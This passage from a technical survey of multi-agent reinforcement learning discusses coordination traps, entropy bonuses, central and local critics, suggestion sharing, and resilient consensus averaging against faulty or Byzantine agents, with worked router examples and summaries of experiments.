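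If it pushes left half the time, the second agent spends equal time in all three positions and the team earns 2/3 per step. Pushing left is better than average by 1/3 at the left end, worse by 1/3 at the right end, and neutral in the middle. These effects cancel, so the gradient is zero and a learner that follows it does not change. But if the agent pushed left only a quarter of the time, the team would earn 10/13, or about 0.77. Even a critic that gave the exact value of every position would not help, because the actor must use the same probability in all three.

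This example is less worrying in practice than the coordination trap, which pulls agents back after small deviations. Here, pushing left half the time is the worst policy available, and after any small deviation the gradient leads further away from it. Real learners estimate the gradient from samples, so random errors would soon move them off this point. The example shows that an agent can sometimes gain by changing its own policy even when the gradient is zero.

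Because of such cases, Zhang and colleagues prove only that the gradient becomes small under their basic actor-critic algorithm, up to the critics' errors, and not that the policies are good.

### Rewarding randomness

Zhang and colleagues propose adding a bonus for random behaviour to the team's objective:

$$J(\pi) + \iota \sum_i \sum_{s} \omega_i(s)\, h\big(\pi^i(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad h(\pi) = -\sum_{a} \pi(a)\ln \pi(a).$$

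The function $h$ is the entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The weights $\omega_i(s)$ set the importance of each state and stay fixed during training, and $\iota$ sets the strength of the bonus. Each agent can calculate its own part of the bonus exactly, so the critics need no change.

In the two-agent game, the bonus keeps both agents trying $a$ occasionally, and a strong enough bonus makes $a$ worth choosing more often. The table shows the best point the agents can reach for several bonus strengths. The last column counts only the game's reward.

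| Strength $\iota$ | Is there still a trap near $(b,b)$? | Probability of $a$ at the best point | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.98 | 1.92 |
| 1.0 | No | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | No | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The trap disappears at a bonus strength of about 0.32. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues requires a much stronger bonus, because its proof needs the bonus to outweigh the curvature of $J$ everywhere. In this game the strength must be at least 1.5, which makes the agents behave so randomly that they earn slightly less than the 1 they would get in the trap. The theorem guarantees convergence to the best policies for the objective that includes the bonus, but these can be poor policies for the team.

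In larger problems, the required strength of the entropy bonus is inversely proportional to the smallest state weight. With ten equally weighted states and the same curvature, the bonus has to be ten times as strong as with one. The theorem also assumes that no action's probability ever falls below a fixed minimum, that influence between agents fades with distance, and that the effect of the starting state fades quickly under every policy. The critics' approximation errors still limit the final accuracy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy suits only some cases because it needs a strong entropy bonus.

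A designer could instead start with a moderate bonus and then reduce it. In the two-agent game, a bonus of strength 0.5 leads both agents to choose $a$ 98% of the time, and they would still avoid the trap if the bonus then fell to zero. The theorem does not cover this schedule, and in other games removing a trap may require a much stronger bonus.

### A central critic falls into the same trap

Lyu and colleagues had already found that a fully centralised critic does not solve this problem. They used the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the reward shown in the table.

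| | Agent 1: action 1 | Agent 1: action 2 | Agent 1: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: action 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: action 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: action 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the agents start by choosing at random, action 1 is worth (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, to both of them. Action 3 is worth about 3.7 to agent 1 and 1.7 to agent 2, so both learn to prefer it. A central critic quickly learns that the pair (1, 1) earns 11, but when agent 1 picks action 1, its actor receives that 11 only a third of the time, and −30 and 0 equally often. Its average update for action 1 is therefore the same as with a local critic. In 50 runs with each type of critic, the agents converged to action 3 and a reward of 5. A single controller that chose both agents' actions always found the pair that earns 11.

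Agents that begin at random escape the trap in the game by Zhang and colleagues, but not in this one, because the penalty for a mismatch is as high as 30. Agent 1 does better with action 1 than with action 3 only if its partner chooses action 1 at least 65% of the time, assuming the partner splits its other choices evenly between actions 2 and 3.

The same thing happened in Move Box, a grid task in which two agents must push a heavy box together. A distant goal earns 100 and a nearby one earns 10. With either type of critic, the agents settled for 10.

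### Noisier policy updates

The noisier policy updates from a central critic can also make learning less stable. The noise comes from what the other agents observe as well as from what they do. In an example by Lyu and colleagues, an agent earns $r$ if its action matches a random signal that only the other agent sees, and $-r$ if it does not. A converged local critic gives the action a value of 0, which is its true average. A central critic receives the signal as input and gives $r$ or $-r$. The agent cannot act on this difference, so the difference only adds a variance of $r^2$ to the updates.

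This extra noise may explain some of the differences in their experiments, most of which used 20 runs per method. In Dec-Tiger, one door hides a treasure and the other a tiger. Two agents can listen for clues before choosing, and they earn 20 by opening the right door together but lose 100 by opening different doors. Agents with a central critic learned to open an agreed door at once without listening, which avoids the worst penalty but gives up the reliable gain from listening first. Agents with local critics did better. In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, the central critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12.

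The two types of critic performed about equally except on these tasks. The experiments on them did not vary the noise alone, so they don't establish that noise caused the poor results, though that explanation fits the theory.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* showed that critics based on the true state add even more variance, and that their bias has no upper limit if they do not also see the agents' histories. The paper found no significant differences between critic types on most benchmarks, partly because many popular benchmarks hide little information from the agents. It recommends a critic that sees both the histories and the state where centralised training is possible, and local critics where it is difficult or impossible.

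### What this means for networked averaging

Networked agents usually cannot train centrally, so the second recommendation applies to them. With complete mixing, each agent learns almost as if it received the team's reward. By the proof of Lyu and colleagues, its converged critic then gives the actor the same expected update as a central critic would. At best, averaging therefore imitates training with a central critic, which also falls into coordination traps.

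DNA-MARL scored close to centralised training on several tasks, but the centralised scores may not be close to the best possible. Averaging gives the agents a common objective, but they still pursue it individually.

The limit is not a strict bound on scores, because the proof concerns expected updates from converged critics, and in a finite run either method can be luckier or learn faster. The proof also does not cover agents that copy whole policies. In the two-agent game, suppose one agent chooses $a$ 50% of the time and the other 10%. Without copying, they fall into the trap, because their probabilities of choosing $a$ sum to less than 2/3. If the second copies the first, both choose $a$ half the time and they escape. If the first copies the second, both choose $a$ only 10% of the time, which puts them deeper in the trap. They cannot use their rewards to decide who should copy whom, because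 both always earn the same.

A designer can check whether a trap is the problem before adding more communication. If the critics agree and predict the averaged targets well, and centralised training ends with a similar return, extra rounds of averaging are unlikely to help. The designer can then make two or more trained agents switch actions, both together and one at a time. If the team's return rises when they switch together but falls when any one of them switches alone, they are in a trap. Training from several starting policies is another test, because runs that get caught in a trap end with clearly different returns from runs that avoid it.

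### Suggestions instead of values

Cooperation is harder still in a social dilemma, where each agent gains by leaving the work to others. Jin, Wei and Montana (2025), in *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, propose that such agents exchange suggestions about how to act. They assume that an agent is always better off when the others cooperate, whether or not it does.

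Each agent keeps a critic for its own private return, a policy for itself, and a suggested policy for each neighbour. It adjusts its policy and its suggestions together to raise its own return, as if the neighbours would follow the suggestions. It also sends its neighbours its action probabilities and its suggestions for the states they have visited. A penalty discourages differences between an agent's policy and what its neighbours suggest to it, and between its suggestions and what its neighbours do. If everyone wants the others to cooperate, the penalty pulls every agent towards cooperation.

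Jin and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on the team's return, which the agents try to raise. But the bound includes a fixed loss that remains even when the policies do not change, so a step can raise the bound and still lower the return. The proof therefore does not guarantee steady improvement.

Suggestions also carry less information than values about how much each agent would gain or lose. If a detour lowers router A's reward by 0.5 per step and raises B's and C's by 0.1 each, B and C will still suggest it, although the team loses 0.3. Averaged rewards would show the loss. Suggestions would not help in the two-agent game of Zhang and colleagues either. An agent that chooses $a$ with probability 0.25 earns 0.5 if its partner chooses $a$ and 0.75 if its partner chooses $b$, so it would suggest $b$.

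### Results on four tasks

Jin and colleagues compared suggestion sharing with five other methods:

- **Critic-parameter averaging**, as in the 2018 actor-critic work.
- **Value averaging**, in which agents average the outputs of their critics and train on the result.
- **Policy averaging**, in which each agent learns policies for all agents and averages the weights with its neighbours.
- **Centralised learning**, with one critic for the sum of the rewards and a separate actor for each agent.
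- **Moral rewards**, which pay independent learners extra for cooperative acts.

Two of the tasks involve shared resources. In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples grow only while the waste in a nearby river stays below a threshold, and cleaning the river earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain, so agents that eat too many ruin the supply. In the third task, navigation, three agents each move to their own landmark without colliding. In the fourth, predation, several predators should approach a single prey, but each gains by leaving the others to do it.

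Jin and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. On all four tasks, suggestion sharing matched or beat every method that averages values or policies. Policy averaging did better than critic-parameter averaging and value averaging, but learned more slowly than suggestion sharing. Suggestion sharing also beat centralised learning on some tasks. The moral rewards were competitive and gave the best score on one task, but did not apply to navigation, where no particular action counts as cooperative.

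In a two-predator version of predation, both agents learned to suggest approaching the prey, and the share of steps in which both approached it rose to nearly 100%. When the researchers removed the penalty for ignoring suggestions, performance dropped sharply. This shows that the suggestions matter, but not that they work better than averaged values, because without the penalty each agent has little reason to consider more than its own return.

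### Do the explanations fit the payoffs?

Jin and colleagues offer two explanations for why the other methods did worse. First, agents rarely experience cooperation early in training, so they have little reason to pursue it. Second, agents with shared values change their policies separately, using estimates that do not reflect the others' simultaneous changes.

The predation payoffs allow a test. The table shows the team's total reward for different numbers of predators that approach the prey.

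| Predators approaching | Total with two predators | Total with eight predators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −120 |
| 1 | −4 | −16 |
| 2 | −2 | −32 |
| 4 | | −64 |
| 7 | | −112 |
| 8 | | −8 |

With two predators, neither explanation works. Each predator that approaches raises the team average by 1 whatever the other does, so changes in the other's policy cannot reverse the advantage of approaching. Two agents acting at random both approach a quarter of the time, so full cooperation is also common at first. A learner with an accurate estimate of the team's return should therefore cooperate without any suggestions. If it does not, its estimate or its training is probably at fault.

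In the main comparison, which used eight predators, the payoffs can trap the team with only one predator approaching. Full cooperation gives the best total, −8, but if one predator is already approaching, a second one doubles the team's loss. If that first predator stops instead, the loss rises to 120. Adding predators improves on having just one approach only when all eight do.

For agents that act independently, this works against cooperation from the start. If each of the other seven approaches with probability $x$, approaching instead of staying away changes the expected total by

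$$120\,\big[x^7 + (1-x)^7\big] - 16.$$

At $x = 0.5$ this is about −14, so an agent with a perfect estimate of the team's return would learn to stay away more often. Approaching is the better choice only if $x$ is above about 0.75, or below about 0.25, where the risk that nobody approaches becomes large.

The first explanation is therefore partly right, since eight agents acting at random all approach at once only once in 256 steps. But more experience of full cooperation would not be enough, because even if a critic had the correct value of −8 for it, the actors would still move away from it, for the same reason as in the Climb Game. The second explanation may also contribute, since the best action here does depend on what the other agents are about to do, but none of the experiments isolates this effect.

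The trap also suggests why suggestion sharing could outperform a central critic. Jin and colleagues assume that each predator is better off when the others approach, so all eight receive suggestions to approach at the same time. These suggestions help all eight get through the stage where partial cooperation hurts the team most, while a central critic gives each actor a reason to turn back. In Cleanup, the moral reward for cleaning may work similarly. Cleaning earns nobody anything until the waste falls below the threshold, and the extra reward gives the agents a reason to keep cleaning.

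### Limits of the comparison

Jin and colleagues were testing their own method, and five seeds per task are few when a method's outcome may depend on which side of a trap it starts on. They set the penalty's strength separately for each task, at 0.1 for Harvest and predation, 1 for navigation and 1,000 for Cleanup, which suggests that a designer would have to tune it carefully. They also made Cleanup and Harvest smaller than in earlier work to save training time, and the smaller versions may make cooperation easier to discover.

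The method also trains $N^2$ policy networks when all $N$ agents exchange suggestions, or 64 for eight agents. Agents can send fewer messages by choosing fewer partners, which did less harm in predation with eight agents than exchanging suggestions half as often. Each agent also reveals its action probabilities in every state it has visited, from which its neighbours could reconstruct much of its policy. Jin and colleagues claim that this discloses less than sharing rewards, values or policies, but they give no formal guarantee of privacy. They also assume that agents make honest suggestions. A dishonest agent could ask the others to do all the work and ignore their suggestions.

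## Averaging when some agents are faulty or hostile

Averaging depends on honest neighbours as much as suggestion sharing does. In a consensus step, an agent gives each neighbour's number a fixed weight, however strange it is. A single agent that breaks the rules can therefore control the whole network, and every defence against this has drawbacks.

### One agent that never moves

Routers A, B and C are again in a line, with the numbers 9, 3 and 0 and the usual mixing matrix. C now has a software fault, so it keeps sending its 0 but never averages.

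| Rounds completed | A | B | C | A if C works properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 5.22 | 3.22 | 0 | 5.33 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 1.24 | 0 | 4.08 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0 | 4.00 |

A and B end up at C's number, 0, instead of the mean, 4. In every round B moves a third of the way towards C's number, but C never moves towards B's. C's row in the mixing matrix has become (0, 0, 1), so the rows still sum to one but B's column sums to only 2/3, and the total loses a third of B's number each round. In any connected network, if one agent holds its number fixed while the rest keep averaging, they all converge to that number, and adding honest agents only delays this.

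New rewards counteract this pull, but their effect fades if the learning step shrinks. Xie, Mou and Sundaram (2021), in *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning*, proved that one agent with a fixed $Q$-value then draws every other agent's value to it with probability 1. With a fixed step, new rewards continue to have some effect. Under the earlier settings ($\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.1$), if C is stuck at 0 for both routes, A's estimate for the longer route settles at 0.65 instead of 9.31, and its estimate for the short route at 0.47 instead of 3.43. A still ranks the routes correctly, but by a small margin. If C sent 1 for the short route and 0 for the longer one, A's estimate for the short route would rise to 1.39, and A would take it.

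### Attacks on consensus learning

*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) uses this weakness to attack the $V$-critic algorithm of Zhang and colleagues. The attacker trains its critic and reward model on its own reward and sends the weights to its neighbours, but skips the consensus step. Its messages are accurate forecasts of its own return. The paper proves that, with linear critics, every other agent's weights converge to the attacker's, and the whole network then learns policies that locally maximise the attacker's return. Since the attacker can also invent its rewards, it can steer the team towards almost any goal.

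In a test with five agents on a 6 × 6 grid, each agent's reward fell with the distance to its own target and with collisions. After 200 training episodes without an attacker, all five reached their targets. With an attacker, only the attacker did. The attacker's reward depended on the other four only through collisions, so they had no reason to go to their targets.

Neighbours could notice an agent whose numbers never respond to theirs, but a lie about rewards is harder to catch. Xie and colleagues proved that if an algorithm always finds the team's optimum when all agents are honest, a single liar can choose the outcome without being detected. Suppose router A wants to use the short route and knows the other routers' rewards. It subtracts their rewards from its own and acts as if it earned 1 on the short route and 0.8 − 1 − 1 = −1.2 on the longer one. The average of the three rewards is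 then 0.33 on the short route and 0.27 on the longer one, so perfect averaging favours the short route. The other routers can't detect the lie because they don't see A's reward, and −1.2 could be true. An algorithm that ignored the lie would also ignore an honest router with the same rewards, so it could not always find the optimum.

### Discarding the extremes

Resilient averaging incurs this loss and is designed to give an approximately correct answer. It guards against Byzantine agents, which may send anything, including different numbers to different neighbours. Xie and colleagues give a simple version for agents that each expect at most $F$ bad neighbours. At every step, an agent does the following.

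1. It collects its neighbours' values.
2. Among the values above its own, it discards the $F$ highest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$.
3. Among the values below its own, it discards the $F$ lowest in the same way.
4. It averages what remains with its own value, which it never discards.

Suppose five routers can all reach one another. A, B, C and D are honest and hold 2, 4, 6 and 8, with a mean of 5. E always sends 100. The table shows one round with $F = 1$ and equal weights on the values each router keeps.

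| Router | Own value | Discards | Averages | Trimmed result | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 24 |
| B | 4 | 2, 100 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 24 |
| C | 6 | 2, 100 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 24 |
| D | 8 | 2, 100 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 24 |

Further rounds bring A up to 6 as well. If E sent 7 instead of 100, trimming would not always remove its value, but the value could do little harm. Any bad value that remains lies between honest values, so the result always stays within the honest agents' range.

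Trimming also removes links, so the network needs spare ones. The standard condition is $(2F+1)$-robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with at least $r$ neighbours outside that group. Each agent discards at most $2F$ values, so that member still uses at least one value from outside its group. The honest agents therefore cannot split into groups that ignore each other. A ring fails this condition for $F = 1$ because each agent has only two neighbours. A complete network of $N$ agents is $\lceil N/2 \rceil$-robust, so it needs at least five agents to protect against one bad agent and nine to protect against two.

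### What trimming costs

B, C and D discarded A's honest 2 along with E's 100, so the routers agreed on 6 instead of 5. If E's 100 had been honest, the correct mean would have been 24, and the trimmed result would still have been about 6. The rule discards values based only on how far they are from the others, so it can also discard an honest agent's poor estimate.

This matters most when one agent bears most of the harm from an action. Suppose an action gives four routers a reward of 1 each and the fifth a reward of −10. The team average is −1.2, but trimming discards the −10, so the routers converge on a value of 1 and take the action.

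Xie and colleagues proved that each honest agent's $Q$-values end up within a distance $R$ of the optimal values for the honest team. $R$ is the largest difference between two honest agents' own optimal $Q$-values for the same state and action. It is zero if their rewards are the same and can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest difference in their expected rewards. The agents are certain to learn the best policy only if the team's values for different actions are at least $2R$ apart. With the rewards of routers A, B and C, $R$ is 1, because after taking the short route once A can expect at most 10 and B at most 9. The team's values for the two routes differ by only 0.6, less than the required 2, so the theorem would not guarantee the right choice even in a network large enough for it to apply. The guarantee is weakest when private rewards conflict, which is when the agents most need averaging.

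A denser network reduces the loss. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, trim each critic weight separately while the agents evaluate a fixed policy. The lasting error in their bound is proportional to the variance of the honest agents' rewards, multiplied by

$$\frac{N}{m} - 1,$$

where $N$ is the number of honest agents and $m$ is the smallest number of values that any of them averages after trimming, including its own. With 20 honest agents, one bad agent and a complete network, this factor is 0.05. If some agent receives values from only four honest neighbours and the bad one, it is 4, or 76 times as large.

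### Limiting how a message can move the critic

Trimming each weight separately can fail, because a combination of plausible weights can still give an implausible prediction. Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) show this in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, using three honest agents and two equally common states. The agents earn 1, 2 and 3 in the first state and −3, −2 and −1 in the second. They model the team reward with two weights, the reward in the first state and the change from the first state to the second. The correct weights are 2 and −4, but a bad agent always sends 5 and −10.

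Trimming removes the 5 along with the lowest honest base level, and the −10 along with the highest honest change. The base level therefore drifts up and the change drifts down. With small learning steps, they settle at about 3.5 and −6, so the model predicts 3.5 in the first state, which is more than any honest agent earns there.

Figura and colleagues' remedy is to reduce each neighbour's message to one number before trimming. With a linear critic, an honest TD step moves the weights only along $\phi(s)$, so agent $i$ can estimate the TD error behind neighbour $j$'s weights $\tilde w^j$ by the same calculation that can expose private rewards:

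$$\epsilon^{ij} = \frac{\phi(s)^\top(\tilde w^j - w^i)}{\alpha\,\phi(s)^\top\phi(s)}.$$

Agent $i$ trims these errors as in the procedure above, averages the rest, and uses the average to take a single ordinary TD step. A bad neighbour can no longer push individual weights in directions that no honest step would take. The agents treat the reward model the same way. In the example, the predictions settle at about 2.5 and −2.5, which are still off by 0.5 but within the honest range.

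The proof assumes linear models, a global state and joint action that every agent observes, at most $H$ bad agents, and a $(2H+1)$-robust network. Under these conditions, the honest agents' critics and reward models converge with probability 1 to a neighbourhood of the correct weights for the honest team. This neighbourhood grows with the differences between the honest agents' rewards and shrinks to zero if the rewards are identical. The actors converge to a neighbourhood of a local optimum if the bad agents' policies eventually stop changing.

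That optimum takes the bad agents' behaviour as given. If a hostile router drops every packet, trimming its messages will not stop it from doing so, and the honest routers can at best learn to work around it.

### How well the 2021 method worked

The experiments used a neural version that the theorem does not cover. It trims the hidden layers one weight at a time and applies the projection only to the output layer. Five agents again had to reach their own targets on a 6 × 6 grid, now over 10,000 episodes of 20 steps and with five random seeds. Figura and colleagues compared plain averaging ($H = 0$) with resilient averaging ($H = 1$) in four scenarios.

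| Fifth agent | What it does | Honest agents, $H = 0$ | Honest agents, $H = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Follows the algorithm | Near-optimal | Near-optimal |
| Greedy | Ignores its neighbours' weights and pursues its own reward | Poor | Near-optimal |
| Faulty | Always sends the same weights | Poor | Near-optimal |
| Strategic | Sends critics trained to lower the others' returns | Driven towards their lowest returns | Near-optimal |

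The first row is the most useful control for a designer, because it measures how much trimming reduces performance when no agent misbehaves. The loss was negligible here, but private rewards conflict little in this task. As in the 2018 navigation test, the comparison left out independent learners, which bad messages could not have affected. It therefore shows that trimming repairs the damage from averaging, but it doesn't show that resilient averaging is better than no averaging.

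### Corrupted links between honest agents

If the agents are honest and only the links between them are faulty or under attack, exact learning is again possible. In April 2026, Lee and Panagou's *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* showed this for QD-learning, and in September *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* extended the idea to actor-critic methods. Each agent compares several copies of the same message instead of discarding unusual values.

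1. Each agent sends its critic and reward-model weights to its neighbours, labelled with its identity.
2. Each agent relays the messages it has received to all its neighbours.
3. For every other agent, the receiver counts identical copies and accepts the most common version if enough copies match.
4. It averages the accepted weights with its own.

In the example of five routers that can all reach one another, suppose E reports its 100 honestly. A receives the number directly and through B, C and D, which makes four copies. If an attacker can alter one message per step, at least three copies still match. A needs two matching copies to accept a number, so it keeps the 100, and all five routers can reach the correct mean of 24. A false number that the attacker inserts on one link arrives in only one copy, so A rejects it.

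In the September method, an agent accepts a message only if it receives at least $r - F$ matching copies, where $F$ is the maximum number of messages an attacker can alter per step and $r$ is larger than $2F$. A path is a direct link or a common neighbour. Any two agents must have either at least $r$ paths between them or at most $r - 2F - 1$, and the pairs with at least $r$ paths must connect the whole network. This gap ensures that two agents either both accept each other's messages or both reject them. The mixing matrix therefore stays doubly stochastic, whereas trimming can make agent A discard B's messages while B still uses A's. With linear critics and full observability, the agents' weights converge with probability 1 to the same limit as without an attack.

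For $F = 1$, three paths are enough. The April version needed seven, but it allowed a stronger attacker, which could corrupt one link in both directions in each of the two rounds. A designer can meet the condition by linking $r$ hub agents to everyone. With ten agents and three hubs, this takes 24 links instead of the 45 in a complete network. A computer can check the condition in time proportional to $N^3$, whereas checking robustness is coNP-complete, and no efficient general method is known for that. However, relaying makes each agent in the five-router network send 20 sets of weights per step instead of 4.

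Lee and Panagou tested the $Q$-learning version on ten robots that had to complete six tasks in order, sending a pair to each. An attacker replaced the values on one link per round with 10,000. The trimming method chose the wrong pair for four of the six tasks, and the new method chose the right pair for all six. This task is particularly hard for trimming to handle because only the robots that go out bear a cost, so trimming removes their honest costs as outliers.

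In the September experiments, ten agents with neural critics had to form a circle around a landmark while one or two links were corrupted. In both cases, the new method matched the rewards of training without an attack, while trimming and the 2021 projection method settled at lower rewards. The test networks were designed to meet the new method's condition.

These exact results depend on honest senders. If router E sends a false value, all four copies match and A accepts it, so relaying protects against a stubborn or greedy agent no better than plain averaging does. Relaying therefore suits teams whose owner controls every agent but not the channel between them. Even then, digital signatures can expose altered messages with much less traffic if the agents can manage keys. If the agents may be faulty or hostile, the designer must choose between trimming, which is biased against unusual rewards,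 and not averaging.
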